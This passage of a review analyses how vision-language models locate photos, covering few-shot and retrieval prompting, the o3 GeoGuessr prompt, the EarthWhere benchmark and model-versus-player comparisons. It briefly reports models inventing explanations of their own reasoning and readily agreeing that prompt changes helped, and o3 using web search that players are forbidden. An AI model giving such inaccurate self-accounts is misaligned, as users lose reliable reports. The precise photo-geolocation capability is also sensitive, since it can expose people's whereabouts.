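| Gemini | 66.6% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4V | 10.2% | 51.3% | 42.2% | – | – | – | – |
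| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.9% | 20.4% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 31.7% | 3.1% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16.5% | 18.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 31.0% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| InternLM-XComposer2-7B | 18.2% | 30.1% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| BLIP-2-2.7B | 29.0% | 30.5% | 0.2% | – | – | – | – |

The wording of the prompt greatly affected accuracy even in the zero-shot tests. GPT-4V was five times as accurate with Must, which requires an answer, as with Basic, although Must adds no geographic information. With Basic, GPT-4V did worse than a program that always names the most common country, so that score mostly reflects how often it declined to guess. BLIP-2-2.7B's accuracy fell sharply when the prompt included the tips, because, according to Wang and colleagues, the model could not handle such a long prompt.

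InternLM-XComposer2 accepts several images in one prompt but scored almost zero whenever it received them. It identified about 30% of the same test images when it saw them alone, so its few-shot scores reflect its inability to handle this kind of prompt, not its geographic knowledge.

### LLaVA probably copied the labels

LLaVA-7B fell from 20.4% to 2.7% with static examples and rose to 31.7% with dynamic ones. Copying the example labels explains both changes. If the model always repeated one of the five static labels, its score would be that country's share of the test set, and one of those countries quite plausibly had the 27 images that would give 2.7%. With dynamic examples, copying works well. Repeating the nearest neighbour's label scores 31.3%, very close to LLaVA-7B's 31.7% and the larger LLaVA's 31.0%.

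Wang and colleagues also suspect that LLaVA copied the examples, which they attribute to the temperature setting of 0. But a temperature of 0 only makes a model give its most likely answer, so a copied answer must already have been the most likely one.

LLaVA's accuracy didn't fall when the examples were shuffled, which hints at how it copied their labels. If it had always repeated the label in one position, such as the first, shuffling would have made it repeat a random neighbour's label. A model that had been copying the closest neighbour should then have lost accuracy, because the more distant ones are presumably right less often. The result fits better with a vote among the five labels, which doesn't depend on their order.

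Other research makes a vote more believable. Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, studied open models of the same period on other visual tasks. For classification, they compared a model that received similar-looking examples with a simple formula that uses no language model:

$$\hat R = \arg\max_R \sum_{i\,:\,R_i = R} e^{S_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $S_i$ is its similarity to the test image. Each example adds weight to its own label, more similar examples add more, and the formula picks the label with the largest total. The model did no better than the formula. When the researchers replaced the example images with random ones and kept the labels, performance hardly changed, whereas random labels made it much worse. They also found that the models tended to copy the last example, but LLaVA's results with shuffled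 prompts do not suggest this.

This is still an inference about LLaVA, because two methods can have the same accuracy but be right about different images. A direct test would compare LLaVA's answer for each image with the neighbours' labels, but *LLMGeo* reports only totals.

### Gemini gained from unrelated examples too

Gemini's score rose from about 67% to about 74% with every kind of example. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 percentage points, so the rise is almost certainly real, but the differences between the four example prompts are too small to distinguish from chance.

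The static examples are the same for every question, so they must have helped without giving any information about where a particular test image comes from. They might have encouraged Gemini to commit to an answer, but the Must prompt already required one and did not raise Gemini's score. They seem more likely to have helped with format, since the labels show how the tester writes country names. The examples also show that the pictures come from Street View and tend to be rural, which may have helped Gemini rule out some countries. Wang and colleagues did not test the five labels without the example images, which would have helped separate these explanations.

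It is not unusual for unrelated examples to help. *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?* (2024) found that almost all models did better with examples than without, that irrelevant examples did no harm, and that similar examples beat random ones by only 3.84% on average. It also gives some evidence that format is not the whole explanation. In most of its tasks, accuracy fell once the example answers repeated one another's wording beyond a certain point. If models mainly imitated the wording, one would expect repetition to help.

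It is more surprising that Gemini gained nothing extra from the dynamic examples, since they included the right country more than half the time. It may have given the labels less weight than its own prediction. Or the examples may have misled it about as often as they helped, because all five labels were wrong for 41.4% of the images.

### The same images as training data

Wang and colleagues also used their labelled images for fine-tuning, which is extra training that changes the model itself. With the Basic prompt, fine-tuning on the 2,418 images raised LLaVA-7B from 18.9% to 56.2%. The model reached only 31.7% when the same images served as dynamic examples, so the fine-tuned model must have done more than look up a similar picture. As with Bharadwaj and colleagues' fine-tuning, some of the gain may not come from new geographic knowledge.

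More training images did not clearly help. A larger set of 6,408 images gave a better result in only three of nine comparisons, and most of the differences were tiny. The prompt still affected the results after training. LLaVA-13B scored 56.7% with the Basic prompt but 39.1% with Must and 34.2% with Tips.

### Examples in words

Few-shot examples can describe a scene in words instead of showing a picture. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) includes a few-shot prompt with two such descriptions. One is of a beach with a famous rock formation, identified as the Twelve Apostles in Australia, and the other is of a clock tower surrounded by red double-decker buses in London. Each comes with a short line of reasoning and the coordinates. Such examples can teach a model how to set out an answer, but they don't show it what local features,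 such as Romanian utility poles, look like.

The reported gains are small. The share of GPT-4o's guesses within 25 km rose from 44.3% with the zero-shot prompt to 45.7% with the two examples. It was 46.9% with a third prompt, which had no examples but asked the model to reason in detail. LLaVA's figures for the same three prompts were 48.3%, 49.6% and 50.5%.

Even these differences deserve little weight, because the scores in the study are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report that the older system GeoCLIP has an average GeoGuessr score of 4,612 on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of 2,997 photos. *GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) lists GeoCLIP's accuracy on the same photos as 34.5% within 25 km, 50.7% within 200 km, 69.7% within 750 km and 83.8% within 2,500 km. Even if every guess lay at the near edge of its distance band, these figures would allow an average of only about 3,930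 points.

A rural image from the American Midwest has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4o got only the continent right, which implies an error of more than 750 km and a score below about 3,025. But they report a score of 4,289.7, which is also GPT-4o's average with the zero-shot prompt on a set of 26,000 photos.

The study's own system, ETHAN, uses fine-tuning instead of examples in the prompt. GPT-4o first receives images with their true locations and writes explanations of how one could work out each location from the image. A second model trains on these explanations and then reasons step by step about new images. Liu and colleagues report that ETHAN averaged 4,550.5 points in GeoGuessr and human players averaged 4,120.3. Given the inconsistencies elsewhere in the study, this is weak evidence that ETHAN was better than people.

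### Coordinates from a database

Some systems extend the idea of dynamic examples with retrieval-augmented generation. They search millions of photos for ones that resemble the test image and put only the matches' coordinates into the prompt.

*Img2Loc* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to search more than four million photos from the sharing site Flickr for those most and least similar to the photo being located. The prompt gives the model the coordinates of the most similar photos as places to consider, and those of the least similar as places to avoid. With the same kind of search, Img2Loc placed 45.1% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 25 km of their true location using GPT-4V, but only 23.4% using LLaVA.

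The retrieved coordinates are often far from the correct location. In *G3*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the five photos CLIP ranked as most similar were taken, on average, about 2,550 km from where the test photo was taken. They trained a new search network that takes location into account, but the average was still about 2,300 km. Wrong references can make a model's guess worse. In one example, GPT-4V located the Selimiye mosque most accurately with no references, because it recognised the building. It located less distinctive scenes more accurately with five or ten references.

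G3 uses four prompts for each image, with 0, 5, 10 and 15 similar locations and the same number of dissimilar ones. The model produces several guesses from each prompt, and a separate network picks the guess that best matches the image. Adding the prompt with five references to the one with none improved accuracy a lot. But it also doubled the number of guesses to choose from, so the references may not explain all of the improvement.

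The separate network also makes the choice of language model less important. When Jia and colleagues rebuilt Img2Loc, it placed 39.8% of images within 25 km using GPT-4V and 29.1% using LLaVA. In G3 the gap was smaller, at 40.9% and 35.9%. A good search system can thus hide much of the difference between two models, which is useful in a product but makes it harder to test what the models know.

In *Street-Level Geolocalization Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bıçakçı, Shingleton and Basiri (2025) searched a database of about ten million photos and gave the model 16 similar and 16 dissimilar locations. They conclude that retrieval makes models much more accurate. However, neither they nor Zhou and colleagues report the same models' scores without coordinates in the prompt, so it is impossible to tell how much the search improved accuracy.

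The database can also make the test too easy. The Im2GPS3k photos and the database behind Img2Loc and G3 both come from Flickr, so a database photo could show the same street on the same afternoon as a test photo, perhaps by the same photographer. Le-Duc and colleagues checked the effect by replacing the Flickr database with OpenStreetView-5M, whose photos come from Mapillary. They included GeoRanker, a later system that ranks candidate locations, and their own GeoSearch, which adds text from a reverse image search of the web.

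| System | Within 1 km, Flickr → Mapillary | Within 25 km, Flickr → Mapillary | Within 750 km, Flickr → Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Img2Loc | 17.1% → 12.9% | 45.1% → 38.0% | 72.9% → 67.6% |
| G3 | 16.7% → 13.5% | 40.9% → 36.3% | 71.2% → 67.0% |
| GeoRanker | 18.8% → 10.1% | 45.1% → 36.5% | 76.3% → 72.9% |
| GeoSearch | 23.9% → 23.6% | 55.5% → 55.1% | 80.3% → 79.8% |

Le-Duc and colleagues attribute the drops to leakage, meaning the Flickr database revealed some of the answers. This is probably part of the reason, especially within 1 km, where GeoRanker lost almost half its accuracy. But Mapillary's photos show roads, while Flickr's show all sorts of things, so the new database may also have been less useful for reasons other than leakage. GeoSearch hardly changed, presumably because it relies mostly on the web. It still isn't a purer test of knowledge, since the test photos are public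 and a reverse image search may find the same picture.

### Few-shot tests of newer models

No published test appears to give a model from 2025 or 2026 labelled example images before asking it to locate a new one. Recent benchmarks are nearly all zero-shot. *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to give clues, step-by-step reasoning, a country and a city. *NAVIG* (2025) adds information its system has gathered about the test image to the prompt, but no solved examples. Li and colleagues came closest with their written example of the Empire State Building, but they did not measure whether it helped.

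Developers have moved towards retrieval and reasoning instead. *Worldwide Image Geolocalization in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts recent methods into retrieval-augmented, reasoning, agentic and hybrid designs.

Studies of other visual tasks only hint at how labelled images would affect current models, and their results conflict. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters and Gemini 2.0, using examples from a different dataset than the question. More examples often made the results worse, and the models tended to copy the example answers, the same problem that the much smaller LLaVA had.

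More recent results are better. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind LLMGeo, tested models on pictures edited to contradict what they had learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. A model that answers "two" may be unable to count the legs, or it may be relying on what it learned about birds. The researchers balanced the example labels as far as possible, so that a model could not gain by repeating the most common one. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures but by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught it the format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both. The smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained less, and shuffling the labels hardly affected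 them.

A large current model might therefore benefit more from labelled street scenes than LLaVA did. For instance, a balanced set of examples might lead a model that answers "United States" too readily to pay more attention to road markings. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the examples could help only if the model could already make out the markings and link them to the right countries.

### Separating knowledge from retrieval

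A zero-shot prompt that requires an answer is the simplest way to measure stored knowledge, because the model's information about the place can come only from its training or the image. A prompt with static examples measures it almost as directly, because the examples can improve the format of the answers but cannot help a model tell Botswana from Namibia unless those countries are among the five examples. The main danger is that the model handles several images in one prompt badly, as InternLM-XComposer2 did, and its score far understates its knowledge.

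Tests that use dynamic examples or retrieved coordinates measure a mixture of knowledge and retrieval. For coordinates, the tester can run the same model on the same images without them. For dynamic examples, the tester can also report accuracy separately for images whose examples do not include the right country. LLMGeo has 414 such images, and a model that copies a label from the examples will always get them wrong.

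Wang and colleagues do not give this breakdown, but their totals allow a rough version. With dynamic examples, Gemini named the right country for 736 images, but only 586 images had the right label among their five neighbours, so at least 150 of its correct answers could not have been copied from the prompt. All 317 of LLaVA-7B's correct answers could have been.

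## Effects of longer instructions, more reasoning and web search

Instead of giving examples, a tester can give the model long instructions for studying the picture. In the best-known attempt, in April 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper showed a photo of an unremarkable beach to OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons for some time before it answers. It correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Piper had built up a long prompt for such pictures. Whenever o3 got one wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the advice to the prompt.

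### The o3 prompt

The blogger Scott Alexander published the prompt in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* on Astral Codex Ten. It starts with a warning about the model's bad habits, such as settling on one town too early or acting as if it had checked satellite images. The model must then list up to ten things it can literally see, go through categories of clues such as climate and buildings, and separate planted vegetation from wild. Next it picks exactly five candidate regions, with the first and fifth at least 160 km apart, and names the evidence that would rule out its top choice. It can search the web if the user agrees. Before answering, it has to argue for nearby places that have the same clues.

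Most of this is sensible, but the prompt also includes a faulty rule for working out latitude from a shadow:

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{H}{S}, \qquad \text{latitude} \approx 90^\circ - \theta + \delta$$

$H$ is the height of an object, $S$ is the length of its shadow, and $\delta$ is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on that date. The prompt gives an error of 0.5 to 1 degree. But the formula works only at solar noon, which the prompt doesn't mention. At 3 p.m. solar time on an equinox, the sun is about 38 degrees above the horizon in Cairo, so the formula would give Cairo a latitude of 52° north, close to London's.

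Some people suspected that o3 had located Piper's beach from hidden metadata, her IP address or earlier conversations, so Alexander took precautions. His first picture came from Street View, but the rest were old personal photos that were not online. He pasted screenshots of them all into a drawing program to remove the metadata and flipped them horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View. Only one picture was taken within a thousand miles of his location. He tested five pictures and then added a sixth, the uncropped version of the lawn picture.

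| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right plateau, at a point about 180 km away |
| Rocks and a homemade flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student's room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio, as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest of the US |
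| Close-up of brown water | Mekong River, Thailand | Ganges River, India |
| House with the lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander concluded that Piper's result was neither cheating nor coincidence. His precautions make the simplest kinds of cheating unlikely, but his trial couldn't show whether the longer prompt helped, because he didn't also give o3 the same pictures with a short prompt. His readers' trials in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* also lack this comparison. One reader used the longer prompt on ten of their own photos. Four guesses were within about 3 km of the correct location, mostly at places popular with tourists, and three were between 3,800 and 10,500 km off.

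Many people nevertheless believed that the prompt mattered. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that o3 played much worse without it, though its author wondered if this gave complex prompts too much credit. Yet o3 impressed Willison (2025) when he asked only "Guess where this photo was taken", as he described in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*. He had to turn off ChatGPT's memory first, because the model was using information from his earlier conversations.

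### The prompt against a plain question

In 2026 the software engineer Sean Goedecke compared the two kinds of prompt in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. The comparison used 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons, Geograph Britain and Ireland, and the nature site iNaturalist. Most showed roads and landscapes, and 12 showed interiors. The work took about six hours and cost $15. Goedecke also ran two newer OpenAI models with the plain prompt.

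| | Median error (km) | Mean error (km) | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83.2 | 440.7 | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, long prompt | 102.3 | 481.9 | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163.3 | 638.9 | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 156.5 | 645.9 | 39 | 77 | 161 |

The long prompt did slightly worse on most measures, but 200 photos are too few to show that it reduces accuracy. It put 49.5% of the photos within 100 km, compared with 54.5% for the plain prompt. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the standard error of this 5-point difference is also about 5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 5. Because both prompts were tested on the same photos, counting the photos that only one of them placed within 100 km would give a more precise estimate, but Goedecke's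 table doesn't include that count.

The test is large enough to make the big improvement people claimed for the prompt unlikely. However, the prompt tells the model to stop and ask the user before searching for comparison images, so an automated run may have tested only the steps before the search. o3 also may not have followed the protocol very thoroughly, since the long prompt added only about a second to its average thinking time.

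A useless prompt can easily look effective when the model is already good. With the plain prompt, o3 guessed within 100 km of the true location on 54.5% of photos. If a useless prompt leaves that rate unchanged, someone who tries it on five photos like Goedecke's has an 86% chance of getting at least two guesses that close, and will probably credit the prompt. Writing a prompt in response to mistakes can also make it look effective, because an unusually bad guess is likely to be followed by a better one whatever the user changes. Goedecke adds that models make up explanations of their own reasoning and will almost always agree that a change to the prompt helped.

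The gap between o3 and the newer models is much clearer than the difference between the prompts. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 placed 32 fewer photos within 100 km than o3 did, a difference of more than three standard errors. Newer general models are therefore not always better at geolocation. A reader quoted by Astral Codex Ten suggested that OpenAI trained o3 on this kind of task because the answers are easy to check automatically, which might explain the gap. Alexander found this plausible but noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably had less such training, did almost as well as the reasoning models on another leaderboard, DeepGuessr.

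Some readers objected that the models might have seen these public photos in training. Goedecke replied that the models would have done better if they had, and that the comparison would still be useful. The first reply rules out that the models remembered most of the photos, but not that they remembered some. The comparison between the two prompts is still useful because both used o3, but the comparison between models is less useful because they may have seen different photos.

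### Instructions that do make a difference

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, tested a shorter version of the same idea. Their prompts contained a true but vague hint, such as "I took this photo near X", and they counted a reply as correct if it named a place within 1 km of the true location. In one condition, the model also had to fill in a checklist of evidence on infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain before answering. They compared 2,538 pairs of replies from three models, each pair using the same picture and hint, and fixed their criteria for success in advance.

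The checklist didn't help. Accuracy rose by 1.04 percentage points at places the models could usually recognise without a hint, which could easily be chance, and did not change at the others. The models filled in the checklist almost every time, so failure to use it doesn't explain the result. Zhang and Wang argue that a checklist can only reorganise evidence the model has already extracted from the picture, which would also explain why Piper's much longer protocol did so little. However, the checklist test covered only 18 sites, and the hint had already given the general area, so a checklist might still help a model choose between countries.

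A brief warning that the user's hint might be wrong worked better. It raised accuracy by 3.94 points at the recognisable places and by 0.46 points, which could be chance, at the others. The warning only made the models rely less on the hint, without advising them on how to read a landscape, so it helps when the picture contains better evidence than the hint.

Wording can also determine whether a model tries to locate a picture at all. In small trials on an online forum in spring 2025, a user sent o3 five landscape photos, each with only the unfinished sentence "This picture was taken". In three of the five conversations, o3 decided to work out the location. Another user got the same result with the same photos and phrase, but o3 guessed none of the locations when the phrase was "Here is a picture". If the wording made no difference, there would be a 1 in 12 chance of all three guesses coming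 with the first phrase, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. The first user then gave o4-mini seven openings, with five photos and five attempts for each. "This picture was taken" again prompted the most guesses, and "Here is a picture" tied for the fewest.

The first user suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on GeoGuessr. A simpler explanation is that the words "This picture was taken" are usually followed by a place or a date. GPT-4o mini, which is less likely to have had special training, responded similarly to the phrase. These trials show that wording affects which task the model performs, but not that it affects how well the model can locate a picture. GPT-4V's fivefold improvement in LLMGeo, when the prompt required an answer, also came mostly from guessing more often.

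### EarthWhere

EarthWhere, a benchmark from October 2025, tests two other ways to help a model, longer reasoning and web search. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 500 questions about countries and 310 about more precise locations.

Each country question shows a 360-degree panorama and offers four countries, usually the right one and its neighbours. The researchers started with 8,041 images from a collection of games by real players. They used one small open model to remove images with giveaways such as flags, distinctive writing or number plates, and another to remove those with too little information. Of the 680 left, they kept the 500 on which people had scored best.

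The precise questions come from videos in which people explain, step by step, how they located a picture. There are 188 from the Chinese site Bilibili and 122 from YouTube. About half the questions ask for coordinates and the rest for a place name, most often a street or town, which earns partial credit:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{consecutive correct levels, starting from the largest}}{\text{levels in the full answer}}$$

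For example, if the hint gives the country as China, a street address has five remaining levels: province, city, county, town and street. A model that gets only the province and city right scores 0.4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall average, 56.32%, without search. The best open model, GLM-4.5V, averaged 34.71%. The overall figure combines country accuracy, partial credit for place names and the share of coordinates within 1 km. More than 60% of it comes from the country questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4% and GLM-4.5V 43.8%. The other open models averaged 19.57% on these questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Unreadable replies may be one cause. Another may be that a small open model was used to remove the easy images, which could have left the ones that similar models get wrong.

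### Scoring the reasoning

EarthWhere also scores a model's written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the videos and proposed the key visual clues. Seven doctoral students checked the clues and kept 861. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether a written answer uses each clue to narrow down the location or support the conclusion, and gives no credit for clues that the answer only mentions.

Some clues are more useful than others, so Qian and colleagues give each one a weight called a Shapley value. This is the average amount by which the clue improves the achievable answer, taken over every order in which the clues could be revealed:

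$$w_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the set of all clues for the picture, and $v(S)$ is Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the quality of answer that the clues in $S$ would allow. Suppose a road marking alone allows a quality of 0.2, a street sign alone allows 0.6, and both together allow 1. The marking adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.3. The sign's weight is 0.7. A model that uses only the sign gets a "thinking score" of 0.7, whereas counting clues would give 0.5.

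The thinking scores are more informative than a bare count, but they are hard to interpret. Their correlation with answer quality averages only about 0.25 across the models and search settings. They also depend on how much reasoning a company lets users see. With search and low reasoning effort, GPT-5 had a thinking score of 0.092 on the Bilibili place-name questions, far below o3's 0.461, yet its answers were slightly better (25.4% against 23.5%). Qian and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low score to the fact that it shows only a summary of its reasoning.

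Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it usually had the highest thinking scores. The researchers found that its judgements agreed well with people's, but they checked this on answers from three other models, so they could not tell whether it favours its own answers.

### When search helped

Web search lowered accuracy on the country questions by 1.72% on average and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. In one example, GPT-4o correctly placed a rural road in Chile from the trees and fencing without web access, but with access it chose Argentina because such landscapes are common there. A plain view of a field gives the model little to search for, and searching may distract it from the clues in the image.

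Search helped more with precise locations. The table shows results without and with search. The first two columns cover the roughly 95 YouTube questions that ask for coordinates, and the last covers about 140 place-name questions from Bilibili.

| Model | Within 1 km, YouTube | Within 200 km, YouTube | Place-name score, Bilibili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1% → 65.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% | 26.1% → 26.8% |
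| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% → 57.3% | 86.5% → 81.3% | 15.3% → 20.1% |
| o3 | 54.7% → 55.2% | 84.2% → 74.0% | 23.9% → 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 27.1% → 52.7% | 68.8% → 71.0% | 16.5% → 20.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% → 63.5% | 81.1% → 81.3% | 23.6% → 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% → 47.4% | 82.1% → 81.1% | 23.2% → 19.2% |

All six models placed more YouTube pictures within 1 km when they could use web search, but four of them placed fewer within 200 km. Search seems to help a model find the exact spot once it has the right area, for example by looking up a shop name, but seems to help little in finding the area. Some of the gain may also come from leakage, because the pictures are from public videos that reveal the answer. The models scored much lower on the Bilibili questions, which mostly show China, as part of a wider regional pattern.

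A search can also strengthen a wrong guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that reverse image searches had confirmed that a 1950s beach photo was taken in Ostend, Belgium, but the beach was on the south coast of England, almost 250 km away. Search also had mixed effects in the interactive test by Mao and colleagues, improving the results of 7 of 13 models on championship rounds and 4 of 13 on the other locations.

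### When longer reasoning helped

Some models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. On EarthWhere's country questions, going from medium to high effort raised o3's accuracy by 1.3% and lowered GPT-5's by 1.5% with search and 2.5% without it. With 500 questions, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

More reasoning seemed to help a little on the Bilibili place-name questions. With search, the average score of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 rose from 21.4% at low effort to 24.4% at medium, then fell to 23.6% at high. On the 26 YouTube place-name questions, their average with search appears to have been 74.2% at both low and medium effort. Qian and colleagues report 78.6% at medium, but that average uses 83.1% for GPT-5, which their full results list as its score without search. Its listed score with search is 69.9%.

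Qian and colleagues also describe a case of overthinking. Asked to name the Chinese city in an aerial photo of Dalian, GLM-4.5V considered Dalian, rejected it because the coastline seemed different, and answered Xiamen. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, argue that equally long reasoning on every image causes more such errors, and trained a model to reason at length only on images that seem to need it.

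## Comparisons with expert players, including interactive play

A model's score is easier to judge alongside human scores, but people's accuracy varies enormously. The eight beginners in Jay and colleagues' test had a median error of 3,737 km. Skilled players are far more accurate, but few studies have tested them and a model on the same locations. Those studies rarely gave both the same views, tools and time.

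### Duels against PIGEON

Much of the data on skilled players comes from 2023, when Haas and colleagues entered PIGEON in GeoGuessr's Competitive Duels. In a duel, two players guess the same locations, which get harder each round. A browser extension took four screenshots covering 360 degrees, sent them to PIGEON and placed its guess on the map. The extension could add a random delay to seem more human, and opponents did not know they were playing a machine. Over 458 duels, PIGEON was more accurate than players at every level, including the Champion Division, the top 0.01% of players. It also won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals.

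Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that players' median errors in these duels were 151 km in the Champion Division, 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. Champions were only slightly more accurate than Masters, but Gold players' median error was about ten times that of Masters, so the meaning of "better than humans" depends heavily on which players a model is compared with.

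The players had a clear advantage over PIGEON because they could move along the road, and they had at least 15 seconds to look for more evidence after it guessed. But they had limited time, and the rising difficulty made everyone less accurate. PIGEON's error was higher in the duels than the 44 km it achieved on randomly sampled game locations. The medians therefore describe hurried play on fairly hard rounds, and an expert with plenty of time and a random set of places would probably do better. The medians may also understate the gap between divisions, because close matches tend to last longer, so the strongest opponents probably played more of the late, difficult rounds.

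PIGEON could only predict where a picture was taken, which it learned from 100,000 GeoGuessr locations. Beating an expert at the game therefore does not require the broad knowledge that a language model has.

Liu and colleagues also report that ETHAN won 85.37% of its games against human players. They give its largest error as about 5,200 km, from a round in which it mistook a desert in Nevada for Mongolia. The two places are more than 8,000 km apart, which adds to the doubts about the study.

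### o3 against a Master player

In April 2025 Sam Patterson, who was in the highest tier of the Master Division, just below Champion, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3. Willison (2025) reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 won narrowly on points, although it made the better guess in only two of the five rounds. A player who loses a round by a few kilometres scores only a few points less, so one clear win can make up for several narrow defeats.

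According to extracts from Patterson's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 also named all five countries correctly and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the right location. Patterson was much faster. He noticed that o3 kept cropping the same parts of an image and got distracted by advertisements, whereas a person knows what to ignore. After about 20 rounds of testing in total, he judged o3 to be at least as good as a top-tier Master player.

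Patterson also checked whether o3 was reading the location from GPS coordinates in the image file's metadata by inserting false ones. When he reminded o3 to read them, it found that they pointed to suburban Bangkok and rejected them because the picture showed what looked like the coffee-growing region of the Andes. This shows that o3 wasn't simply copying the metadata, but it is a rather easy test of whether false metadata can mislead a model, since Thailand was obviously wrong. Coordinates in a neighbouring valley would have been harder to dismiss, and Zhang and Wang's experiments with vague hints suggest that models do rely on plausible hints.

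A more serious objection is that o3 could search the web, which players are not allowed to do. In the Austrian round, it looked up a website address that it had read in the image and found the town's name on the site. Patterson later repeated the two rounds in which o3 had used search, this time without search, and reported nearly identical guesses.

The result is weak evidence of who is better, because there were only five rounds and they were easy. Scott Alexander, who tried the same pictures for Astral Codex Ten, could often get within 10 to 50 miles without any training. About half of the pictures contained a sign with a place name, including one that welcomed visitors to Puerto Parra. On the world map, an error of 10 miles earns about 4,950 points and an error of 50 miles about 4,740, so small differences in where players click may decide the winner. A few other people who tried the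 set also beat o3's score. Still, o3 was a general model with no announced training for the game, and it kept up with a very good player.

### Anthropic's "approaching superhuman" claim

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much larger test, using 6,000 Flickr photos. It used only photos with precise location tags, removed those that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the set by continent. The models saw one photo at a time without metadata, image search or other tools. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The table shows the results alongside the figures from PIGEON's duels.

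| | Median error (km) | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1% |
| *Champion Division* | 151 | – |
| *Master Division* | 174 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 | 16.7% |
| *Gold Division* | 1,714 | – |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It acknowledges that no people tried to locate these photos, that Flickr pictures are more varied than Street View scenes, and that the human players could pan and move.

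Being able to move should have helped the players, so taken alone it makes the models' lower errors more impressive. Players also know the quirks of Google's cameras, which doesn't help with holiday snapshots. Other differences favour the models, which had no time limit and whose photos did not get harder as the test went on. Removing photos that are impossible to locate also lowers the median error a lot. If a third of the photos are impossible to locate, three quarters of the guesses on the rest must be close for half of all guesses to be close.

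Flickr users also tend to photograph the same places. Haas and colleagues found that in four standard sets of Flickr test photos, between 58% and 77% of the photos were taken within 100 metres of a photo in PIGEOTTO's training data, compared with 8% for a set of random Street View scenes. A model is more likely to have learned what a popular square looks like than an ordinary road, and Anthropic's results fit this. Mythos Preview's median error is close to PIGEON's 44 km on Street View, but it placed 23.7% of its guesses within 1 km, compared with 5.4% for PIGEON. Part of that difference must come from Mythos Preview's ability to read signs and recall addresses, which PIGEON lacked, but many of the photos probably also showed well-known spots.

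PIGEOTTO's results show how much the choice of photos matters. Its median error was 70.5 km on IM2GPS, 147 km on Im2GPS3k, 333 km on YFCC26k and 383 km on YFCC4k, all sets of Flickr photos. Compared with the players' medians from the duels, PIGEOTTO would look better than a Champion on the first two sets and clearly worse than a Master on the other two. Mythos Preview's median is about a quarter of the Champions', but PIGEOTTO's varies more than fivefold between sets, so a gap of that size could come from the photos alone. This comparison can't show whether the gap is real. Ranking Opus 5 as "roughly level with Master Division players" because 181 is close to 174 treats the numbers as more precise than they are.

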